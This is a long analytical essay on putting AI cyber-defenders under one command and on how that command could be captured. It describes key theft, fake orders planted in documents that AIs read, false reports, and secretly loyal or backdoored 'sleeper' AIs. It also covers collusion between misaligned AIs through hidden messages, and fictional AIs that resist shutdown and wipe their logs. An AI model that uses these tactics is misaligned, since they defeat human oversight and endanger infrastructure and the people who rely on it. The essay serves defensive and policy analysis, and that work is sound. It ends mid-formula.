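# Unified command of AI defenders as a target for capture

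## What a unified command of AI defenders would be, and why it is proposed

Unified command of AI defenders is an arrangement in which many defender AIs take orders from one authority. A defender AI detects or blocks the actions of a hostile AI, or of people using one, or repairs the damage they cause. Companies and governments already use AI systems to look for software flaws and watch networks for intruders, but mostly each runs its own. The case for putting these systems under one authority starts from the danger of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and owners did not intend, that is capable enough to try to take over infrastructure or whole states.

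Other AI systems about as capable as the hostile one might exist, and most of them might do what their owners want. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) ask whether those systems could stop it. They published the essay on the forum LessWrong and wrote part of it with the help of AI. It is useful for the distinctions it draws, but it reports no experiments, and they describe their estimates of who would win in each field as speculative.

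Ten defenders that each match the attacker have ten times its capacity together, and Barten and Martin add that lawful defenders may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. But the attacker does not have to fight all ten at once, and it needs only one of the many weak points they must secure. Barten and Martin call this a "single domain theorem", though it is closer to a definition than to a proved result: if the attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and victory there is enough for a takeover, then the defenders' success in every other domain will not prevent it.

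Separate defenders can do badly as a group even when each one is reliable. Suppose that twenty defenders guard twenty entrances, that each holds with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and that the attacker needs only one to fail. The chance that all twenty hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To improve those odds, a commander has to find the weakest entrance, move effort there, and pass a repair made at one entrance to the other nineteen before the attacker tries them. Each of these steps is hard when the defenders have separate owners.

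### What the split costs

Defense is split partly because of who owns the infrastructure. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that private companies own and operate most critical infrastructure, and that their first duty is to their investors. A power company has good reason to protect its own control room but much less reason to spend money protecting a rival's.

One result is duplicated work. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let intruders into a system. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes a senior official who wanted to stop defenders wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". The official gave no figure for the waste, and some overlap is useful because a second scan may catch what the first missed. Overlap does harm when ten teams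 scan the same popular program while an obscure one goes unscanned. Efforts to coordinate have also been duplicated. According to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard each started their own vulnerability hub within a few months. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, hopes the hubs will work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

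Warnings also travel slowly, while attacks are getting faster. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, whose 16th Air Force defends US military networks, said in August 2026 that autonomous AI agents now do in minutes and seconds the reconnaissance and attack-writing that used to take months or years, as ExecutiveGov reports. Congress passed an act in 2022 that would oblige operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours, but the rule that would bring this duty into force was still awaiting White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. Until it takes effect, most private operators report only if they choose to. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, encourages companies to share information by limiting their liability. That law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress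 renews it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

A common authority could shorten the delay in patching vulnerabilities but not eliminate it. In March 2026, the security firm Mandiant found that patches lagged behind working exploits by seven days on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Part of that delay arises because some vendors prioritize patches poorly and volunteers who maintain open-source software struggle to keep up. A commander could get warnings out sooner and send engineers to help, but people would still need time to write, test, and install each patch.

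Borders and permissions are harder to deal with. A defender may lawfully stop a hostile AI if its owner agrees. But the owner may refuse, either because he wants his AI to take over or because he does not believe it is dangerous. Barten and Martin suggest that perhaps only an official police AI could act then, and only once the hostile AI had broken a law where the police had jurisdiction. If an AI copied itself onto servers in five countries, defenders would therefore have to deal with five sets of permissions.

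Even within its own country, a private defender is not legally free to follow an intruder everywhere it goes. In Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section makes no exception for people who break into a third party's server to remove a hostile AI. The attacker can ignore these limits, spread to any machine it can break into, and hire people with stolen money.

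### Legal forms a defender could take

Barten and Martin sort defensive AI into five forms, each modelled on an institution that already fights human wrongdoers. The law constrains some defenders much more than others.

| Form | What it may do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Few legal options outside the clients' own servers |
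| AI police | Act against lawbreakers with wider permissions than a company has | Needs a broken law, and has no power outside the state's territory |
| AI army | Act abroad, under the law of war | Typically may not act against the state's own citizens; other states may treat its operations as acts of war |
| AI security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Discovery can lead to escalation |
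| AI sovereign | Perform the functions of a state, or closely advise its chief executive, and do whatever the constitution allows | The constitution, and possibly the need for a democratic mandate |

Authority increases down the table, though unevenly. An army can go where the police cannot, but it typically has no power over a citizen at home whose AI is the problem. The police would have no grounds to act against a hostile AI that gained power through persuasion alone, without breaking any law. Each step down the table closes a gap of this sort and gives more power to whoever directs the defender. Barten and Martin conclude that the first four forms would therefore have to answer reliably to a country's political leadership. They leave open whether the public would accept the fifth.

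The list also shows a limit on what unification could do. A state could bring its own police, army and security service under one authority by changing its laws, but this would not give that authority power over defenders in another country. A command that covered every place a hostile AI might run would have to get the consent of many governments or act without it. Barten and Martin consider looser rules for defensive AI as another possible solution, but warn that such rules could themselves be a threat.

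### What defenders can pool

"Working together" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about unified command goes away once these meanings are distinguished. Defenders can pool information, such as warnings, lists of flaws and records of an attacker's methods. They can pool decisions, so that one body or procedure settles which threat comes first and what to do about it. They can pool credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let someone act inside a system. They can also pool force, meaning the computing power they run on and their ability to disconnect machines, delete software or shut down a service.

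Organisations can pool information, decisions and credentials separately. A hospital may tell its neighbours about an attack without letting any of them into its network. It may also promise to follow a common decision but keep its own credentials, in which case it can still break the promise. Pooling credentials is a larger step than it looks on an organisation chart, because once someone else holds them, the hospital can no longer stop an action by refusing.

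Four arrangements follow from how much the defenders pool.

Independent defenders share nothing with one another. Each owner monitors its own systems and makes its own decisions, so other owners learn of an attack only when it becomes public or when the same attacker reaches them.

Under information sharing, owners send warnings and reports of flaws to each other or to a common hub, and each owner still decides whether to act on them. A warning may reach everyone in a second but change nothing at a company that has no staff to respond.

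Joint action by agreed rules goes further. The owners settle in advance what they will all do and on what evidence. For instance, they might agree that every member blocks an AI service once three members have separately confirmed that it is hostile. The number of independent approvals that an order needs is its quorum, here three. Each owner keeps its own keys and machines. Barten and Martin's worked example comes close to this arrangement. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into connected systems. Two separate monitoring systems detect this, one by watching network traffic and the other by watching how AI systems use computing power. Their alerts go to a crisis centre shared by several organisations, where AI tools draft a common plan, and human operators cut the system off in time. The story is invented, and every organisation in it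 cooperates. Still, it shows how companies can coordinate without a commander and how independent monitors can catch what safety tests miss.

Information sharing and joint action by rules are both forms of federated defence, in which the defenders have separate owners and no single authority can give orders to all of them.

Under a unified command, a single authority sees the reports, chooses the response and gives orders that the defenders carry out. It usually holds either the keys to their systems or a key that they accept as proof of a valid order. It can move defenders from a quiet sector to a threatened one without asking the owners. It can also stop two defenders from undoing each other's work, as when one is keeping a compromised machine running to study the intruder and another is about to wipe it.

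The same properties make the command worth attacking. Capture means gaining the use of the command's authority, and it takes three forms. In seizure, an adversary takes over the people or machines that issue orders, or their credentials, for example by stealing the command's signing key and using it to switch the defenders off. In impersonation, the adversary leaves the real command untouched and sends false orders that subordinates accept as genuine, such as an instruction to disconnect a healthy backup system. In corruption, the real command still issues the orders, but the adversary steers its decisions, for example by feeding it false reports until it sends the defenders against a harmless AI. The adversary may be the misaligned AI itself or a person who wants to use the defence for their own ends.

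### What exists in late 2026

The United States has built a hub for information. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check that reported ones are real, and set priorities for repairs. It opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, not an order for companies to fix flaws. Besides information, it pools a ranking of which repairs matter most and a little labour, since industry and government engineers work together on some repairs. The owner of a vulnerable system still decides whether to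 install the patch.

Gold Eagle is also limited by its membership. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that avoiding duplicate scans "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will scan what they like and report to whom they like. She also called the central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target", so the worry about concentration arises even when no one is in command. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Gold Eagle's legal footing is also weak. An official told reporters at the launch that it would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the 2015 information-sharing law was renewed, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

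Real command exists inside single organisations. The same executive order told the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to issue Binding Operational Directives for the defence of civilian federal systems. Federal agencies must follow these directives, but private companies need not. Similarly, the 16th Air Force monitors and hardens the military's own networks around the clock, and shares threat intelligence with allies, industry and other agencies.

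The "Super Intelligence Force" sounds more like a command than any of these. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name follows an order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* quotes the announcement, which gives the Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the American lead in the technology. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying Deutsche Welle, reported that the White House had released no official details of the Force's powers. Most of what outsiders know comes from a charter that reporters obtained.

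The charter gives the Force broad authority to determine how government and the technology industry should respond to AI threats, according to the Croatian broadcaster N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, relaying POLITICO's account. The products it lists are more modest: measures to improve readiness, a report on AI risks, and recommendations. The Force has 120 days, though the White House chief of staff may extend its life or hand its functions to another agency. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) writes that the Force will consider how the government could respond better "using existing authorities". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the Force had no durable strategy backed by authorization from Congress. None of these accounts gives the Force any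 defender AIs of its own, keys to anyone's systems, or the power to order a company to use its AI in a common defence. The full charter has not been officially published, so this reading could change.

The Justice Department has since set up a task force of its own, the nearest thing to a coordinator for Barten and Martin's AI police. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties under a memorandum of 13 October 2026. The task force organises the department's enforcement work on AI, keeps investigations from conflicting, and acts as the main point of contact with Clayton's Force. At its request, prosecutors must notify it before they open a case or bring charges. It coordinates investigators and lawyers, and none of its listed duties involves directing defender AIs.

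## The argument that a shared command becomes the best target

The fullest argument against giving one authority command of AI defenders that belong to many owners comes from writing about armies. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) asks what happens to a military when machines replace the people who pass orders down and carry them out.

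An army can act as a unit because the people in it break large orders into small ones. An order to take an island becomes, a few ranks down, a course for one ship and a target for one gun crew. The commander's authority gives him control of the force only because the ranks below him do this faithfully. Defender AIs under a unified command would have to do the same. If a coordinator (the agent that assigns work to the others) were told to isolate a hostile AI, it would have some defenders block the AI's network addresses, others disconnect the machines it runs on, and others search for copies.

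Torges's case depends on the first three premises below. The conclusion that the command is the best target in the whole defence also requires the fourth.

1. Defenders carry out valid orders, so whoever can issue valid orders controls the defenders.
2. The fewer nodes it takes to direct a decisive share of the defence, the fewer an adversary has to compromise. A node here is any person or machine that receives orders and passes them on.
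3. Replacing people in the chain with obedient AIs removes the chance that someone refuses a bad order.
4. An adversary goes for the target that yields the most control for the least effort.

To see how much the second premise matters, suppose that a defence has 1,000 defender AIs and that an adversary needs 600 of them to win. If every defender takes orders only from its own owner, the adversary has to break in 600 times. If ten coordinators direct a hundred defenders each, it has to compromise six coordinators. If one command directs all ten coordinators, it has to compromise only that command. A node's reach is the share of the defence that an adversary can direct or disable by compromising that node. Across these three cases, reach rises from 0.1% to 10% to 100%.

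The decisive share may also be much smaller than 60%. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to take over a state, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in.

The third premise concerns people who refuse orders. Human armies require obedience but leave a little room for judgment. A unit may question an order that does not fit what it sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If an order has to pass through ten officers and each would independently refuse it with probability 0.2, it gets through with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If nine of the officers are replaced with machines that always obey, it gets through 80% of the time. Real officers do not decide independently, since they talk to each other and watch what the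 others do. They also sometimes refuse good orders, and Torges accepts that a force splits into units working against each other if its members follow their own judgment too often.

Torges sees this replacement happening already at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the US Air Force's plans for "loyal wingman" drones, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous ones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. A drone mothership goes further by taking a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and working out each drone's movements itself. In principle, the process could continue until one person commands a fully automated force, and a corrupt order from that person would meet no resistance.

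This premise depends on how people design the machines. An engineer could build a defender that refuses some orders, and Torges considers refusals on narrow grounds, such as legality, as a possible safeguard. But Forethought gives reasons governments may prefer plain obedience. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves legality to its human operators, and many people would not trust a machine to overrule a general who insists that his order is lawful. In a war or an emergency, there would also be less time to argue about whether an order is lawful.

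### Three adversaries

Torges names three kinds of adversary who could exploit a concentrated command. Outsiders have to break in, for instance by hacking. Insiders already hold some of the authority. In a fully automated chain, the only insider left is the person at the top, so the insider threat is a coup by the commander. Misaligned components are AI systems within the chain that pursue their own goals, and Torges also includes systems that make a catastrophic mistake.

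In a defence against a misaligned AI, outside attackers may be hard to distinguish from the defence's own components. If the hostile AI and the coordinator come from the same developer and had similar training, the coordinator may be misaligned in the same way while commanding the defence.

Insiders can also unknowingly work with misaligned components. Forethought considers a plotter who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal to him. The coup might well succeed for a while, until the systems take power for themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* explains that a plotter is badly placed to prevent this because he has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time.

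### Seizure and impersonation

To seize command, an adversary must first gain control of whatever the defenders accept as proof of authority. If they obey any order signed with a certain digital key, the adversary has to steal the key, take over the machine that signs with it, or bribe or threaten someone authorized to use it. A sensible first order would tell every defender to reject the old key and accept a new one that only the adversary holds. This would lock out the real commander, perhaps before he noticed anything. The defenders would then stop protecting their owners and start working for the adversary, using the access they already have to hospitals, banks and power stations.

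The subordinates would see only a correctly signed order. The commander would be the first to notice trouble, when he finds orders in the log that he did not give or discovers that his own no longer work. By then it may be too late, because defenders that can isolate a thousand infected machines in seconds can disconnect a thousand healthy ones just as fast. Subordinates might raise an alarm about an absurd order, but only if they were built to judge an order's content as well as check its signature.

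An adversary can seize part of a force without going through the command. Forethought describes plotters with far better hacking tools than anyone else, who break into many autonomous military systems at once, disabling some and taking control of others. Such attacks would also work on defenders with separate owners, and they are easier when the systems share a flaw.

Impersonation is easier for the adversary but usually gains it less. The adversary needs only a message that the subordinates will accept. It might forge a weak signature, resend an old, genuine order, or use an emergency procedure, such as a rule that defenders obey a deputy when they lose contact with the centre. If the subordinates are AIs that read instructions in ordinary language, the adversary can also insert a fake order into a document that they are only supposed to analyse.

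An adversary who forges orders gains only what those orders can achieve before the real command contradicts them. Forgery also leaves more signs for the defenders to notice than seizure does. Headquarters receives acknowledgements for orders it never sent, and subordinates receive conflicting instructions. An adversary who can also block messages to headquarters delays both signs. Good cryptography prevents much of this forgery, but it does nothing against seizure, because a stolen key produces a genuine signature.

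### Corruption through reports and advice

The simplest way to corrupt a central command is to give it false reports. It learns most of what it knows from its subordinates' messages, so someone who can shape enough of those messages can determine whom it treats as an enemy.

Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical military exercise in which someone inserts a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label marking the strike as fiction disappears along the way. The officer at the end sees three reports that agree, although all of them come from one invented event.

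Something similar has happened by accident, without AI. On 9 November 1979 a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to an American diplomatic account from the time, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit changed its alert status. The checks were fast enough for the aircraft to be recalled, but software that acts on a warning within seconds would have acted long before they finished.

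An adversary needs access to one of the command's sources to corrupt its reports, and that is usually easier to get than access to the command itself. The adversary's control is limited, because it can only cause orders that an honest commander would give if the reports were true. The defenders would see nothing wrong with the orders themselves. To detect the deception, someone would have to trace the reports back and find that they all came from the same source.

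Bad advice can mislead a commander just as false reports can. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on software that turns large volumes of data into recommendations for military decision-makers, warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. A person who approves a system's recommendations dozens of times a day, with no other view of the battlefield, adds little protection if someone has tampered with the system.

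### Corruption through hidden loyalty

A more ambitious adversary would build its influence into the defenders before deployment. Forethought calls an AI secretly loyal if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create such systems, though officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries might also do it.

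In the route to a coup that worries Forethought most, a chief executive first replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, which can look like ordinary management. He then tells those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Because AI systems now do the work, no employee is in a position to report it. Each generation designs the next and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the company sells its systems to the military, where they behave well in every test, enter service in large numbers, and carry out a coup when he gives the signal.

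The military's own checks may come too late to stop this. By the time the military buys the systems, the company's internal AI may already have put great effort into helping them pass those checks. Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the training data and the model's inner workings. If one company is far ahead of the others, it may be the only one able to inspect its own products.

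According to Forethought's April 2025 report, researchers had already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them, as a proof of concept. But the deception was basic and easy to discover, and installing a secret loyalty in a prominent system would have taken so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought does not claim to know whether they will improve faster than methods of concealment.

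If the coordinator in a unified command has a hidden loyalty, the people in charge can in principle remove the coordinator and keep the rest of the defence. But if the subordinates have the hidden loyalty, replacing the command achieves nothing, because the defenders were obeying someone else from the beginning. This second danger does not depend on central command. Twenty companies with separate keys would face it too if they all bought their defenders from the same supplier. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw disables or subverts many defenders at once because they share a model, a supplier or a key.

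A human faction may not need to hide anything. Forethought also describes a military that trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but gives them no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders from a head of state who has pressed for obedient systems during a crisis. Outsiders allowed to read the specification could see this flaw in advance, but it would be harder to get the commander to accept the correction.

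### A command corrupt from the start

The people who build a command may also let an AI they shouldn't trust design it. The best-known example is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Rival misaligned AIs jointly design Consensus-1, the system that is supposed to bind them.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work of fiction, reuses the name Consensus-1. It changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors and having its misaligned model, Agent-4, resist being shut down. According to a reader's comment on the work, Consensus-1 rules the Earth and enforces a treaty that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources of space and Deep-2, a Chinese AI, to 50%. The remaining quarter is distributed through human arrangements, such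 as selling companies the right to mine asteroids. A robotic police force deals with anyone who takes more than their share.

This Consensus-1 does what its designers built it to do, and the problem is in the terms of its design. Nobody steals a key from it or sends it a false report. Monitoring would therefore find nothing, since the system never departs from its normal behaviour. People would have to catch the problem while the design was still under discussion, and they would have to be able to read the design.

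The AI Futures Project scenario also shows how such an inspection might fail. The American president orders two AIs to test each other: the misaligned Agent-4 and a competing company's Elara-3. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise, and some that no human team could have designed unaided. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. Chinese experts ask their own AI to help interpret the published results, and it quietly steers them towards doubting the American verdict.

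The story helps identify the weak step, which is that people who cannot check an AI's design themselves end up asking another AI about it. It is not evidence that the events are likely, because its authors chose what the characters could do.

### Whether scattered defenders would lose anyway

One reply to Torges's argument is that an AI able to capture a well-run central command could also defeat the defenders one at a time. If so, splitting them up would lose coordination without improving safety.

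If a hostile AI is far ahead of every defender, it probably matters little who commands them, because the AI could find flaws in many different systems at once. When the gap is smaller, the AI may be able to capture a shared command by deceiving one official or stealing one key, even if it could not break into 600 separate networks without someone raising the alarm. Capturing the command is also more useful to the AI than defeating a defender, because it lets the AI use the defenders' forces rather than just removing an obstacle.

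The reply is weakest against insiders. A general with legal authority over all the defenders, or an administrator with access to the signing key, could not outmatch even one good security company on skill. Their power comes entirely from their position, which would not exist without a central command. The same is true of a misaligned coordinator that is no more capable than the defenders beneath it. So even if the reply rules out the strongest outsiders, two of Torges's three adversaries remain.

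### Whether scattered AIs would collude

Another reply is that scattered AIs may not stay scattered. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes the popular hope that people could keep powerful AIs in check by having them supervise each other. That hope assumes that AIs with different goals would have no reason to be loyal to one another.

The essay first describes three ways superhuman AIs might cooperate. Two very good reasoners may reason so similarly that each can predict the other's choice by examining its own, which would let them strike a bargain without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code and agree to build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs, then give it all their resources. And they might hide messages in ordinary text, for instance in slightly odd phrasing that only another superhuman AI would notice.

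All of this is speculative, and the essay's main argument does not depend on it. Rivals who hate each other often combine against someone weaker, as colonial powers did. The essay attributes this to how easily the rivals can talk to each other. A tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other gets an occasional audience with each, while the two nations negotiate constantly. Each nation can use the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip with its rival, and the rival can make a better offer than the tribe could. People who tried to play one AI off against another would be in the tribe's position, because the AIs could exchange a thousand proposals while the people were reading one.

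If this is right, the count of nodes in the second premise is unreliable. A federation of twenty defenders might look like twenty separate targets even though the AIs had already agreed on a common policy. The federation would then have a command that no human had appointed and whose keys no human could revoke.

But others doubt that the AIs would agree so easily. A comment on the same essay argues that partly aligned AIs would form their own coalition, because concern for humanity is an obvious point of agreement, and that the misaligned ones, whose goals are selfish and differ from each other, would unite only to oppose it. The commenter compares this with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation between OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent implausible because they are so unequal in power and negotiation would involve so much friction.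 Gatlen also expects an advanced AI to fear that its successor will not share its values, which would make it hesitant to hand everything to one it had designed with a rival. The essay concedes in a footnote that each party might try to sabotage the joint successor in its own favour, though it predicts that superhuman AIs would manage at least as well as countries do with treaties.

In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, two AIs deal with the problem of trust by merging. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and DeepCent's AI, then called Deep-1, joins with the stolen copies in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both then work throughout the company, so dependent on each other that neither can easily betray the other.

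Collusion on this scale would require most of the defenders to be misaligned. If only two in twenty are, they would still face eighteen defenders trying to stop them. If most are, a unified command does not help, because its coordinator and subordinates would come from the same untrustworthy group and would communicate constantly as part of the job. The possibility of collusion is a reason not to rely on AIs to check other AIs under any arrangement, so it does not particularly support central command.

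### Whether a centre is easier to guard

The most practical reply is that a central command could put more money and skill into security than most companies, which guard their networks badly. It could hire the best engineers, keep its signing keys in special hardware, require several people to approve a dangerous order, and rehearse its response to a break-in. Few electricity cooperatives can do any of that. If the centre is a hundred times harder to break into than an ordinary company, an adversary might prefer to attack fifty companies.

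This objection disputes the fourth premise's hidden assumption that the value of capturing a command rises faster than the difficulty of capturing it. The objection is fair, and counting nodes is not enough to answer it, because six weak coordinators may be easier to compromise than one strong one. But a more valuable target also attracts more effort. A state that would never spend a year and a large budget on breaking into one water company might spend both on a command that directs every defender in the country. Forethought notes that militaries remain vulnerable to cyberattack despite significant security measures, which suggests that money alone would not make such a command secure.

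Guarding the command also works much better against outsiders than insiders, because keeping intruders out doesn't stop a commander who already has access. Some security measures can even strengthen his position, since secrecy and restricted access reduce the number of people who might see what he is doing. Requiring a second person's approval would constrain him, but Torges expects commanders to resist checks on their own orders, and they usually have to agree before anyone can install one.

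### Central enforcement and decentralised defence at their strongest

Those who favour a central enforcer can point to how law works. Inside a functioning state, most people can trust strangers because a police force stronger than any criminal will act if someone cheats. No such force exists between states, and their agreements often fail. A federation of defenders resembles a group of states. Suppose that nineteen owners agree to cut off a dangerous AI and the twentieth, who profits from it, keeps it running. The AI needs only one willing owner to survive, so the enforcer must be able to overrule him without his permission.

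Advocates of a unified command accept that obedience turns authority into control, because they want a command to work that way. They dispute that having few nodes makes it easy to capture, and they would add that the risk of capture has to be compared with the risk of having no enforcement at all. Ben Zweibelson, who directed an innovation group at US Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" in which a single AI authority with no rival might free humanity from war, or might set off a catastrophic war between those who have such a system and those still trying to build one (Zweibelson 2023). In his account, the danger arises before any capture, since other countries may refuse to live under a command they do not control.

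Forethought, which is concerned about coups, advises governments to avoid putting AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Someone who believes that a misaligned AI is a greater danger than a coup could accept that advice and still build the command.

Those who favour decentralised defence can accept all of Torges's premises and use them in their own argument. They dispute the case for unified command, particularly the belief that defenders must obey a common superior to act together. They propose that defenders act jointly under agreed rules instead. An adversary then has to deceive or compromise many organisations, and each additional attempt is another chance for someone to notice. A large attack is also harder to hide than a small one. A plotter inside one company gains only that company's defenders, which the other defenders are free to treat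 as hostile. Forethought uses similar reasoning about military AI, recommending that governments buy from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough systems to stage a coup.

An owner who refuses to cooperate is a difficulty for this position. The usual answer is that the other nineteen can block traffic from his machines even if they cannot switch them off. That would contain an AI that needs something from outside his servers, but perhaps not one that already has everything it needs there. The position also depends on the defenders being different from one another. If all twenty owners run the same model and install the same supplier's updates without checking them, an adversary that compromises the supplier can reach all twenty, even though each owner still has his own keys.

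## What formal models say about one centre and many

Whether ten separate defenders are safer than a single command depends on how hard each is to capture, how many an adversary needs, and whether capturing one makes the next easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a single command has a 2% chance of capture in any year. Ten separate defenders have less to spend on security, so each has a 10% chance, and they act together only when at least seven approve an order. The next section gives breach rates measured in experiments.

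### Seven approvals out of ten

An adversary has to capture at least seven of the ten defenders to make them carry out a false order. If captures are independent, the probability that exactly k defenders are captured is C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k defenders from ten. For seven, this is 120 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^3, or 0.00087%. Adding the probabilities for eight, nine and ten brings the total to about 0.0009%. The command is roughly 2,200 times as likely to be captured as seven or more defenders, even though any one defender is five times as likely to be captured as the command.

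An adversary that only wants to stop the ten from acting has an easier job, because once it holds four of them, the other six cannot reach seven approvals. The chance that four or more are captured is about 1.3%, not far below the command's 2%.

If an order needs approval from q of ten approvers, an attacker must capture q of them to forge an order and 11 − q to block all orders. Raising the quorum makes false orders rarer but paralysis more common.

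| Approvals needed | Captures to forge an order | Yearly chance | Captures to block every order | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 10 | under 0.0001% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.3% | 7 | 0.0009% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.16% | 6 | 0.015% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.015% | 5 | 0.16% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.0009% | 4 | 1.3% |
| 9 | 9 | under 0.0001% | 2 | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | under 0.0001% | 1 | 65% |

The best row depends on which mistake would do more harm. A false order to disconnect hospitals may be worse than a day without joint action, but that delay may be fatal if a hostile AI is copying itself across the country.

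The blocking figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if every honest defender is online, agrees with the others and answers in time. If one honest defender is down for maintenance, three captures among the other nine are enough to block everything, which has a 5.3% chance of happening. If security were weaker and each defender had a 30% chance of capture instead of 10%, the chance of a forged order would still be only 1.1%, but the chance of paralysis would be 35%.

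The federation also loses individual members far more often than the command falls. In any year there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten falls. On average one does, which gives the adversary a tenth of the defence, while the command's 2% chance of losing everything amounts to an average loss of a fiftieth. Splitting the defence therefore raises the average loss fivefold while making a total loss very rare. This is worthwhile if losing one defender does little harm and losing seven is a catastrophe, but not if one defender can do great harm with the access it already has. For example, a captured defender inside a power company's control room can cut the power without anyone's approval.

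### A flaw that all ten share

Now suppose all ten defenders run the same software, and each year the adversary has a 3% chance of finding a flaw that gives it control of all ten at once. The chance of a forged order becomes 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.000009, or just over 3%. The federation is now more likely to be turned against its owners than the single command is. Raising the quorum does not help, since even requiring all ten approvals would leave the chance at 3%. The chance of paralysis rises to 4.2%.

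This comparison is fair only if the command's 2% already covers every way of turning its forces, including flaws in its subordinates. If its subordinates run the same flawed software as the federation's defenders, the command faces the 3% risk from that flaw as well as the 2% risk of its own capture. Its total risk is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%, and the federation is safer again. So a common-cause failure favours the command only if the command is better at avoiding it, perhaps because it tests its software more carefully or buys from several suppliers.

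Buying from different suppliers helps, though less simply than one might expect. Suppose each supplier's software has an independent 3% chance of a flaw that gives the adversary control of every defender running it, in addition to each defender's own 10% risk.

| Who supplies the ten defenders | Chance of forged orders | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Two suppliers, five defenders each | 0.56% | 7.1% |
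| Ten suppliers | 0.0045% | 2.9% |

Moving from one supplier to two makes forged orders about five times rarer but paralysis more common. The adversary now has two flaws to look for, and either would give it control of five defenders, one more than it needs to block every order. Diversity reduces both risks only when each supplier's share is small.

The same problem affects monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study groups of AI monitors that watch an AI agent for signs of misbehaviour. The two work at the Federal Reserve, and their paper is preliminary, with illustrative parameters throughout. Suppose that each monitor's reading contains random error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The error variance of the average of N monitors is then

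σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

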